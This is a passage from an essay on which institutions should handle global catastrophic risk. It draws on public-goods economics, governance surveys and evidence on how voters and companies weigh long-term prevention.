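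Tenure protects a professor's salary but not her grants or her standing among colleagues. Many people who study catastrophic risk are postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, so they don't have tenure. Britain ended tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s.

Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher at University College London (UCL), found that a university could make a dissenter's life uncomfortable without dismissing him. In 1993, by his account, his department accused him of not teaching the philosophy of science, because his course covered the humanitarian aims of science as well as its intellectual ones. He complained to the head of the university, who had his work investigated, and he won a long-delayed promotion. He says the harassment continued, and he retired early in 1994. But he also says UCL had given him nearly 30 wonderful years to teach and study what he liked.

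### Institutions that last

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, once counted the Western institutions that date from before 1520 and have survived intact. *Uniquely Universal*, by Higher Education Strategy Associates, reports his count as 75, of which 60 were universities. Later editions of Kerr's *The Uses of the University* give about 85 and 70. In both versions, roughly four in five of the survivors are universities.

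Kerr's count includes only institutions that survived, and many universities did not. Germany had 35 universities in 1789 and lost 18 of them in the upheavals that followed the French Revolution. By one estimate, only about one in five American colleges founded before the Civil War survived. Kerr also counted the Catholic Church as a single institution but counted universities one by one, which makes universities look more exceptional than they are.

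Even a fair count would not show that universities care about the future. They may last because every generation wants degrees, or because they are good at resisting change. Kerr (1981) had reason to suspect the second explanation. In *The Failure of Academic Reform in the United States and Western Europe*, he judged that the years since 1960 had probably seen more attempts at academic reform than any period since the University of Bologna was founded in the twelfth century, and that these attempts had not gone well.

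A long-lived university can be useful for work that takes longer than one career. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, has measured carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii since 1958, first under Charles David Keeling and then under his son. But a university's survival doesn't guarantee that any particular project will last. Oxford, where teaching began more than 900 years ago, closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 after 19 years.

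### Knowledge or wisdom

Maxwell thinks universities have the wrong purpose. He argued this in *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984) and looks back on the argument in *How Universities Have Betrayed Reason and Humanity* (2021). Universities practise what he calls knowledge-inquiry, in which academics first acquire knowledge and society then applies it. He wants them to practise wisdom-inquiry, which starts from "problems of living" such as war, poverty and climate change. By wisdom he means the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others.

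He presents this as a demand for more rigour. Anyone trying to solve a problem should state it clearly, then propose solutions and criticise them. Working on a subordinate problem can help, as long as it stays connected to the main one. If universities exist to promote human welfare, their main problems are ones that people solve by acting. A new drug, for example, cures people only if they take it. By giving priority to acquiring knowledge, which is a subordinate problem, universities neglect the main ones.

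In *Can Universities Save Us From Disaster?*, Maxwell (2017) argues that pursuing scientific knowledge without wisdom has been disastrous. He argues that science made modern industry, farming, medicine and weapons possible, and that these brought habitat destruction, mass extinction and far deadlier wars. Before modern science, people lacked the power to do so much damage, so their lack of wisdom mattered less.

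He traces the mistake to the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, whose thinkers hoped to learn from science how to improve society. In his view, they made three errors:

- They thought scientists simply test theories against evidence. In fact, physicists also assume that the universe follows unified laws. They would reject a theory in which gravity reverses next Tuesday, even though it fits every observation so far. Maxwell wants scientists to state such assumptions openly and try to improve them.
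- They did not see that people should examine their aims in the same way elsewhere in life. Many global problems, including climate change, began with aims that looked harmless.
- They used scientific methods to study society, which produced the social sciences, when they should have helped people use those methods to run it better.

Under his reforms, social scientists would go out into their communities to help people resolve conflicts. Citizens would form councils to work out what governments should do. The university would act as a "people's civil service", doing openly for the public what officials are supposed to do in secret for governments. Research would continue as a secondary task. As a first step, he suggests that every university hold a regular symposium where all its members could discuss what the university is for.

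The philosopher Steven Yates praised much of Maxwell's 1984 book but thought its programme was utopian and lacked a realistic strategy. He also thought that many problems need political action more than better inquiry, and wrote that Ethiopians were starving because of a corrupt and incompetent government. *In Defence of Seeking Wisdom* (Maxwell, 2004) replies that the programme was one of gradual improvement, and that Ethiopia's government had professed Marxism, so bad ideas were part of the problem. On strategy, Maxwell cited Voltaire and Diderot, who he said changed the world with little more than "argument and wit". But he reports that his own 14 books and 160 papers have had no discernible effect on universities.

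Maxwell has some sympathy for another objection, that universities produce superb knowledge and that tampering with their methods because of a disputed philosophical argument would be dangerous. The history of vaccines supports it. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 depended on decades of research by people who could not have known the virus would appear.

Maxwell is least convincing about what his reforms would have achieved. If universities had adopted them in 1984, he suggests, humanity might have dealt with global warming long ago, Britain might not have voted for Brexit and Donald Trump might not have won in 2016. Global warming and both votes had many other causes, and Maxwell concedes that the size of the effect is open to question. A more modest version of his argument is much stronger. Universities mostly reward discovery, but discovering a risk doesn't by itself reduce it. Scientists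 have understood for decades that greenhouse gases warm the planet, and emissions have kept rising.

### What academics are paid to do

A young academic needs to publish in journals that her own discipline respects, but a paper on how a pandemic might cause the electricity grid to fail doesn't fit in a virology journal or an engineering one. If she is a philosopher, the departments where she applies for a permanent job will want someone who can teach logic and ethics, and may not know how to judge five years of work with virologists. It is therefore sensible for her career to study something more familiar.

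Peer review adds to the pressure to propose conventional work. Suppose four reviewers score research proposals out of ten, and a funder supports those that average at least 8. A solid, familiar project that gets 8 from everyone is funded, but an unusual one that gets 10 from two reviewers and 4 from the other two averages 7 and is rejected. Maxwell adds that senior academics, who have the most say over which ideas get attention, also have the most to lose if standards change.

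More money might not solve this. Bostrom warned that too much of any extra funding might go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with their usual methods, at the expense of larger ones such as machine superintelligence. His list of neglected risks includes some related to the idea that we are living in a computer simulation, which many reviewers would not consider worth studying. Their caution holds back good speculative work, but it also keeps out a lot of bad work.

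Most grants last only a few years, so researchers must show results quickly and start looking for the next grant well before the current one ends. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who had failed to win grants for her work on mRNA. She shared a Nobel prize for that work in 2023, after it helped make the COVID-19 vaccines possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that traditional funders find it hard to support projects as far-reaching and interdisciplinary as his centre's. Universities may therefore need philanthropists to fund research on unusual risks.

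At least one incentive does encourage academics to influence policy. Britain periodically assesses its universities' research and uses the results to distribute public money. In the 2021 round, a quarter of the score depended on impact outside academia, and Cambridge's philosophers submitted a case study called *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*. Advising a government can now earn money for a philosophy department. Maxwell dislikes the emphasis on impact because an impact can be harmful and valuable research may have none for decades. Even when research helps, a university can prove that a minister quoted a report but can't prove that the report prevented a pandemic.

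### Dung beetles and human extinction

Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in August 2012 to show how little attention academics paid to existential risk. He found fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles, *Star Trek* or zinc oxalate, a chemical compound.

The result of this comparison depends heavily on the search terms. The blog post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeated it with Google Scholar in February 2019, counting work published since 2018.

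| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| All of those, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

Adding a few obvious search terms for human extinction cut the ratio of dung beetle papers to human extinction papers from about four to one to about three to two. Leaving out entries that Google Scholar had found only in citations put human extinction ahead. But in a sample of the papers, those from the dung beetle search were about dung beetles, while many from the human extinction search had nothing to do with existential risk. Adding "mass extinction" brought the human extinction count to more than twice the dung beetle count, but nearly all the extra papers were about natural history.

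A count like this is reasonable evidence that few academics were studying human extinction as a subject in its own right, and that it was easier to publish on beetles. But it doesn't measure how much work people were doing to prevent extinction. A virologist who improves flu vaccines, or a physicist who models the smoke from burning cities, may reduce the risk without using the phrase "human extinction". Paper counts also leave out most of what governments do, such as searching for asteroids and securing nuclear weapons, and they don't measure how much good another paper would do.

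The blog post suggests a more practical explanation for the gap, which is that dung beetles are easier to start studying than human extinction. A student can collect beetles in a park with her professor and some traps, but in 2019 she would have found few courses on human extinction, few reliable methods for studying it and hardly any lists of open questions. Cremer and Kemp note that the field has grown considerably since Bostrom's count.

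## The case for dividing the work

Many people who study catastrophic risk think the best institution depends on the risk and the job. For example, a university can study an asteroid but cannot deflect it, and a foundation that pays for a nuclear treaty conference cannot sign the treaty.

Baum divides the work by risk, largely according to who controls each one. He gives governments the leading role on asteroids and nuclear weapons and considers markets more useful on AI and climate change. Governments own the nuclear weapons and, he believes, pay for most asteroid science. AI and climate change both involve very profitable work by some of the world's largest companies, so their decisions matter a great deal. These companies can also make money from some of the solutions. Using less energy cuts a company's bills as well as its emissions, and customers who want today's AI products to be safe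 may end up paying for research that makes later systems safer. Biosecurity needs both governments and markets. During COVID-19, drug companies developed and manufactured vaccines while governments supported the development and distribution.

Baum compares risks with one another and doesn't think markets should lead on any of them. He expects externalities to limit market solutions for every catastrophic risk.

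*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Global Challenges Foundation, also discusses which actors can help, but it puts more emphasis on governments. When it was released, HuffPost described it as recommending action by the world's governments. Its recommendations for climate change include carbon taxes and tradable emissions permits, which are government policies that work by changing what companies find profitable. The report's view is therefore closer than it looks to that of Baum, who asks where the important decisions are made, though the report focuses mostly on who can change the incentives.

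### The largest, the smallest or the total

Economists have a more precise way to decide how many actors a job needs. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules, a best-shot rule under which only the largest contribution counts and a weakest-link rule under which only the smallest does.

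If three actors contribute 1, 4 and 10 units of effort, the protection that everyone receives is

- max(1, 4, 10) = 10 under the best-shot rule
- min(1, 4, 10) = 1 under the weakest-link rule
- 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 under the sum rule

The rules also give different answers about where extra effort should go.

| Contributions | Best shot (max) | Weakest link (min) | Total (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 10 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
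| The largest contributor adds one unit: 1, 4, 11 | 11 | 1 | 16 |
| The smallest contributor adds one unit: 2, 4, 10 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| The smallest contributor gives up: 0, 4, 10 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| All three share the work equally: 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Sharing the work equally halves the protection under the best-shot rule and multiplies it by five under the weakest-link rule, so whether everyone should do their part depends on which rule applies to the risk.

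In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries, treating each rule as a separate problem. He summarised the argument in Resources after that year's climate talks in Bali. His best-shot case is a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful mission would save everyone, and a single country would have reason enough to pay for it. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link case, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to stop it. The last natural case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help. Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today, because some states are too weak to take part. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the sum rule, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

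A government with a space agency could handle Barrett's asteroid by itself. A company could build the spacecraft but would have nobody to charge for deflecting the asteroid. A very rich foundation might be able to pay for a small mission, since NASA's DART test cost about $325 million. Deflecting a much larger asteroid could cost far more.

Nobody can eradicate a disease alone, and any government whose territory still has the disease can block eradication. Outsiders can pay for vaccines and send staff. This is often the most useful thing a rich country or foundation can do, because more spending at home adds nothing once the disease is gone there. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) argues that every country therefore has a selfish reason to help weak states become stable.

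No institution can solve climate change alone either. In 2007, Barrett estimated that the United States and China each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem. China's share has since grown to nearly a third, but about two thirds still comes from everyone else. Companies, cities and charities can all cut emissions, but only governments can require others to do so.

### Who tries to avoid paying

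Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, people undersupply a weakest-link good less severely and a best-shot good more severely. If two actors each contribute 5 to a weakest-link good and the third cuts its contribution from 5 to 4, the third actor's own protection falls to 4 because the others can't make up the difference. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a group's survival may depend on each member. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported it.

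With a best-shot good, everyone who could do the job hopes that somebody else will. Suppose two countries would each gain $40 billion from a mission that costs $10 billion. Either would pay if it had to, for a net gain of $30 billion, but would rather let the other pay and gain the full $40 billion. If they decide separately and neither has any reason to go first, the symmetrical solution in game theory is for each to act with a probability of 75%, because waiting is then worth 0.75 × $40 billion = $30 billion, the same as acting. The chance that neither acts is 0.25², or about 6%. Adding more countries makes the mission less likely to happen. With five, the same reasoning puts the chance that nobody acts at about 18%.

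This need not contradict Barrett's confidence about the asteroid. His asteroid threatens extinction, so any large country would gain enormously compared with the cost of stopping it, and governments would have 25 years to talk to one another. Countries are more likely to leave less dramatic work to others, such as looking for undiscovered asteroids, because each space agency can reasonably hope that another will pay for the next telescope.

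The weakest-link result has a different limitation, which is that it assumes actors contribute little by choice. A government that has lost control of half its territory may want to vaccinate children there but be unable to, and it would need help more than a better incentive.

Problems that follow the sum rule become easier if everyone knows how much effort is enough. Suppose contributions of 1, 4 and 10 avert a disaster, and the threshold is exactly 15. If any of the three drops out, the disaster happens, so even the smallest contributor has a strong reason to stay. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25, cutting a contribution by one unit raises the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, so each actor will be tempted to cut a little. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used simple game theory to identify when rational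 players will let a catastrophe happen even though all would be better off avoiding it. In laboratory games, he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg found that groups usually averted the disaster when they knew the threshold and usually failed when it was uncertain, as it is for dangerous climate change.

The three rules also show that Baum's division by risk is too coarse, because one risk can involve jobs of every kind. The choice of institution should therefore start from the job. Inventing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot job, which one university laboratory or company might do for the world, while stopping outbreaks everywhere is a weakest-link job. Screening DNA orders is also a weakest-link job, since somebody trying to build a virus needs only one supplier that doesn't check. In AI, a good safety method could come from a single laboratory and spread to the rest, but holding back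 dangerous models is a weakest-link job.

### Many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, favoured polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-making bodies, each with some independence, learn from and check one another. She argued against looking for one authority to solve each collective problem.

Ostrom first tested this on American police forces in the 1970s. Reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones, but she and her colleagues found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrolling and answering calls, while larger organisations had the advantage in work such as running crime laboratories.

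Ostrom later applied the argument to climate change. She accepted that the world needed a global agreement but thought it dangerous to do nothing while waiting for one. Cleaner air and lower fuel bills give cities and households local reasons to cut emissions, and others can copy what works. She acknowledged that polluting industries might move to places with weaker rules, and that some people would benefit from others' cuts without making their own.

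*How to save* (2019), published by Together First, a campaign for better global governance, makes a similar case for catastrophic risks in general. It observes that international cooperation is moving from top-down treaties towards voluntary commitments, so it urges campaigners to work with small groups of countries and public-private partnerships as well as the UN. It still maintains that universal membership gives the UN a legitimacy that small groups lack for establishing new norms.

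Voluntary commitments may not be enough, though. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory game in which players pledged chips towards a shared goal. When the organisers added a way to name and shame people who gave too little, players made more ambitious pledges, but most gave less than they had promised and barely more than they would have without it. Barrett's explanation is that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". Ostrom thought people often build such trust by dealing with each other repeatedly, which is easier for farmers sharing a canal than for nearly 200 countries.

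The other main objection to sharing responsibility is that important work may end up being nobody's responsibility. Each institution can assume that another is doing the work, or can correctly say that the work is outside its own mandate.

### Where the gaps are

The best evidence on dividing the work comes from *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of international bodies, treaties and expert networks. Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, both then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, first produced it for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019. For each hazard, they recorded what was covered and what was not.

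| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Good detection, warning and planning for deflection | Preparation for an impact |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Broad coverage of human, animal and plant disease; a ban on biological weapons | Inspections under the ban; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | Treaties, funds and scientific reviews | Plans for extreme warming and tipping points; limits on extracting fossil fuels |
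| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Non-binding decisions and a ban on military use | Binding rules for almost all civilian research and use |
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, nuclear inspectors, monitoring of weapons tests | Deep enough cuts to rule out nuclear winter; preparation for the aftermath |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists and observatories | Any global body with a mandate; a standard system of alerts |
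| Advanced AI | Company policies, expert groups and general principles | Any direct international law |

Money and staff were spread very unevenly. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year, while the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people. Volcanoes received less international attention than asteroids, although Rhodes and Kemp estimate that supervolcanoes erupt about once in 17,000 years, far more often than a globally catastrophic asteroid hits.

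Some of this has changed since 2019. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, although parties to the treaty need not apply it to national security. Nuclear arms control, however, has weakened. The Global Challenges Foundation (2023) warned that its safeguards were "unravelling at an alarming rate".

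The most serious gap lies between the specialised bodies. An asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption could cause the same kind of famine, but the people responsible for asteroids concentrate on preventing an impact, nuclear treaties on preventing a war, and volcanologists on observation. All of them leave the famine to the general disaster system. The UN's disaster office and its main framework are designed mostly for ordinary natural hazards, and Rhodes and Kemp doubt that they could cope. Nobody has the authority to coordinate the response to a global catastrophe, or the job of looking for new catastrophic hazards.

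The survey doesn't show that overlapping responsibility caused these gaps. Too few bodies are responsible for volcanic risk, while three international organisations for human health, animal health and food share disease warnings and work together reasonably well. The asteroid network, made up largely of scientists in national agencies and research institutes, is among the best arrangements in the survey, although it depends heavily on a few partners, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major one withdrew. A sensible response would be to keep the overlapping centres and give one body the narrower job of finding what they have all left out.

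### Restraining the producers

In interviews about his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, Kemp has since argued that most global catastrophic risk comes from a few powerful groups, not from humanity as a whole or from human nature. Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* quotes him naming the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. His view makes the question of who should help seem secondary.

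There is good evidence for the concentration. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own close to 90% of the warheads. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI. *Financing Our Final Hour*, a chapter in the same anthology as the 2024 version of the survey, concludes that a small number of investor-owned companies are fuelling future catastrophe and finds that research on business ethics has largely ignored the problem. The claim is less straightforward for fossil fuels. The think tank InfluenceMap linked 57 producers to about 80% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022, but most of those emissions came from customers burning what the producers sold, and governments own many of the largest producers.

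If Kemp is right, who can stop a weapons programme matters more than which institution funds a research centre. Suppose three producers create risks of 1, 4 and 10 in 10,000 a year. Halving the largest risk does as much good as eliminating the other two. On this view, a charity that helps the largest producer manage its risk slightly better may do harm if it makes the producer look responsible and so delays real limits. The priorities would be disarmament, limits on fossil fuel extraction and binding controls on AI companies. Kemp also wants to cap personal wealth and have citizens' assemblies make major decisions.

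Barrett's framework allows for this in a chapter on "mutual restraint", in which countries agree on what they ought not to do. Such agreements are easier to negotiate when there are few producers, such as nine governments. But restraint is often a weakest-link good. If one AI company stops and its customers move to a less careful rival, the risk may hardly fall.

Defenders of dividing the work argue that a policy aimed at a few powerful groups misses some risks. Nobody causes asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions, and no small group is responsible for natural pandemics. Cheaper technology is also steadily increasing the number of people who could cause a disaster with biological weapons, so such a policy will miss more of the risk over time.

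They can also reply that restraint requires a division of work too. Campaigners did much to win the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but states had to negotiate it, and it does not bind the nuclear powers because none has joined. Limits on AI would need researchers to work out what to measure, inspectors with legal powers, and companies willing or forced to give inspectors access. In their survey, Kemp and Rhodes similarly recommend that companies remain involved in governance while others moderate their influence. In *‘Goliath's Curse’* (2026), a review of the book for Resilience, Otchere complains that it offers no way forward. That is a fair criticism of an argument that identifies the powerful as the problem, because restraining them also takes power.

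Governments are the obvious candidates to restrain companies, but they are also on Kemp's list of producers. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the head of an AI company account for just 8 percentage points or so, mainly because a government could see the company becoming too powerful and stop it. These are largely gut estimates, but they suggest that a government strong enough to restrain every AI company would also need to be restrained by courts, legislatures, other countries and an independent press.

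## Who looks far ahead and who can act quickly

An institution can have all the powers a job requires and still do it too late. Its time horizon is how far into the future its decision makers have reason to care about results. The evidence only partly supports the view that politicians look no further than the next election and executives no further than the next quarter, while foundations and universities can wait.

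### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties, over five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. Because some counties always favour one party and some years are good for the president everywhere, they controlled for both effects statistically.

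When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness was much the better investment. Increasing it by 1% over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so each extra dollar saved

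(0.105% × $47 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

Flood defences keep working after that, so counting later cycles raises the saving to about $15. These figures are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37. A government that had already built the best defences would also gain less from the next ones.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief in the year before an election about as much as relief over the previous three years, and ignored preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. Neither result points to simple impatience, although Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for work on catastrophic risk, because almost all of its benefits are shared.

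When Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 Americans directly in 2021, however, 69% said they would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said they would do the opposite (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a clear majority preferred prevention. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

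Respondents may say what sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven referendums solely on disaster prevention that state legislatures had called since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislature-called referendums in general.

The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but don't know who has paid for it. The survey told people what the governor had done, and a referendum puts the project on the ballot. In an ordinary election, voters would have to find out for themselves that the president had strengthened a levee, and the news doesn't cover floods that never happened. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short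 advises officials to spend more on prevention and explain why.

Support for prevention can fade quickly, though. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is very large. Something similar happened nationally with masks. The federal emergency stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and in early 2020 it had about 12 million.

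Even a visible policy may win few votes. When California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas threatened by wildfire, incumbents gained no votes overall, according to *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities*. They gained modestly where insurers had previously caused little disruption, which suggests that voters consider whether a policy does enough as well as whether it exists.

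All of this evidence concerns hazards that people have seen. People who have lived through a flood can picture the next one, but nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. A politician who spends money to prevent such a pandemic would probably find it even harder to show that the money did any good.

### Impatience or distrust

Healy and Malhotra compared periods only about two years apart, which may be too short a gap to reveal impatience. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe an experiment with a much longer gap. They told Americans that Social Security, the public pension system, would eventually run short of money, and that a reform would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some respondents read that the crisis was five years away,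 and others that it was forty.

Support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was forty years away. But the delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government. It also mattered less to respondents who were told that the reform would be easy to carry out. The two political scientists found little sign that people cared less about the future or worried that they would be dead by then. Respondents mostly doubted that politicians would keep the money for its purpose for forty years.

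If distrust is the problem, better-designed institutions might help. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reports later experiments in which support for a fuel tax to repair roads was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the money instead of Congress. People were also more willing to pay if the tax went into a trust fund that the government could use only for the stated purpose. Giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials made little difference. Many proposals for protecting future generations involve such officials, so these proposals may do little to persuade taxpayers.

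Distrust of a government's long-term funding promises can be reasonable. In 2010 Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was supposed to provide $2 billion a year for preventing disease. Two years later Congress cut more than $6 billion from the fund's future budget, largely to help pay doctors who treat elderly patients.

### The next quarter

The best-known evidence of short-term thinking in companies comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, for which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 senior financial executives and interviewed 20. In the survey, 80% said their company might cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance if it looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 55% said it might delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value, and 78% would give up some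 value to make earnings smoother.

Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16% on money that cost the company 12%, so it was worth doing. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' earnings forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss the forecast by ten cents a share. At technology companies, the second figure was about 51%.

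Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached took part, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do. Most described small or moderate sacrifices. The researchers add that such sacrifices may even be sensible for the company, since investors can punish a missed target severely. Still, safety work, like maintenance, is easy to postpone, because skipping it improves this quarter's results and the harm may not appear for years, if ever.

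Pressure from the stock market can't be the whole explanation, because executives at private companies gave similar answers. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School doubts that such pressure does serious damage to the economy. If investors were forcing companies to neglect the future, corporate research spending should be falling, but Roe (2022), in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact*, points out that it has been growing faster than the economy. Investment in equipment has fallen, but Roe (2021), in *Looking for the Economy‐Wide Effects of Stock Market Short‐Termism*, argues that the stock market isn't responsible, because investment hasn't fallen faster in the United States than in Europe and Japan, where large companies depend less on the stock market.

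Roe and Graham et al. could both be right. A company might delay a project for three months to please analysts and still spend more on research every year. Investors can also be very patient when they expect to be paid. For example, much of Anthropic's valuation is based on profits that the company has yet to earn.

Roe's most useful point for catastrophic risk is that people blame short time horizons for harm that comes from selfishness. A factory that pollutes a river harms its neighbours today, and its owners would have no more reason to stop if they planned a century ahead. A perfectly far-sighted AI company would still ignore most of the harm that a disaster did to outsiders, because it could never pay for all that harm. Giving executives longer contracts would not change this.

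### Long-lived institutions, short grants

Foundations and universities often outlast governments and companies. Most American foundations have no closing date, and universities make up about four in five of the very old institutions Clark Kerr counted. But academic research grants usually last three to five years, and many foundation grants are shorter.

A university may well still exist in 2500, but that does little to help a research centre within it that depends on renewing its grants. Suppose a centre needs 20 years to finish its work and has an 80% chance of renewing each grant. With three-year grants it needs six renewals, so its chance of lasting is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With ten-year grants it needs only one renewal, and the chance is 80%.

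Longer funding can lead to more influential research. In a 2011 study, the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit, with similarly accomplished biologists on government grants. The institute supported people instead of particular projects, initially for five years, and tolerated early failures. Azoulay's team found that the institute's scientists wrote far more of the most-cited papers, but also more papers that did badly, as one would expect of people taking risks. The study can't separate the effect of longer funding from that of greater freedom.

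Longer grants can also commit a funder to the wrong risk. A foundation that promised in 2015 to spend all its money on asteroid research for ten years would have had nothing left for AI. Endowing a few posts and keeping the rest of the budget flexible would be a reasonable compromise.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Several countries have given an official the job of defending future generations. The best-known is the commissioner created by Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, who advises Welsh public bodies and reviews their work. The Act also requires those bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. They must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they explain why.

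The commissioner's clearest apparent success was the cancellation of a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the plan, and the Welsh first minister rejected it in 2019 against a planning inspector's recommendation. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so he might have done the same without her. That year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure and described its duties as deliberately vague and aspirational. The Act has changed how Welsh officials justify their decisions, but it is much harder to show that it has changed what they decide. Wales has no control over UK defence, so the commissioner can do little about nuclear war.

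Officials with stronger powers have not lasted as long. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could demand information about bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could hold up legislation. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court. In 2012 the government's new ombudsman law reduced the commissioner to a deputy with fewer powers. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but a parliament has a clear reason to remove an official who can delay its plans.

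Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and other parliaments have copied it. The Finnish committee's 17 members question the government about long-term trends and study the effects of new technology, but they rarely handle bills. Finland is unusually well prepared for emergencies, but that probably owes more to its history with Russia than to the committee, because the country was stockpiling essential goods long before 1993.

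The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill would go further. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), they proposed

- research bodies inside government that study the long term,
- "posterity impact assessments", in which lawmakers would have to examine how a bill affects future people,
- assemblies of randomly selected citizens who would deliberate on behalf of future generations, and
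- a house of the legislature devoted to future generations.

Congress had something like the first of these until 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. There is a little evidence for the third. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. These groups gave higher priority to difficult long-term problems than groups who spoke for themselves. But the residents were only giving advice, and it would have been a harder test to ask them to agree to a tax. No country has tried a house for future generations with a real share of legislative power. Its members would also have to guess what future people want, and two members with opposite views on nuclear power could both sincerely claim to speak for them.

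### When there may be little time

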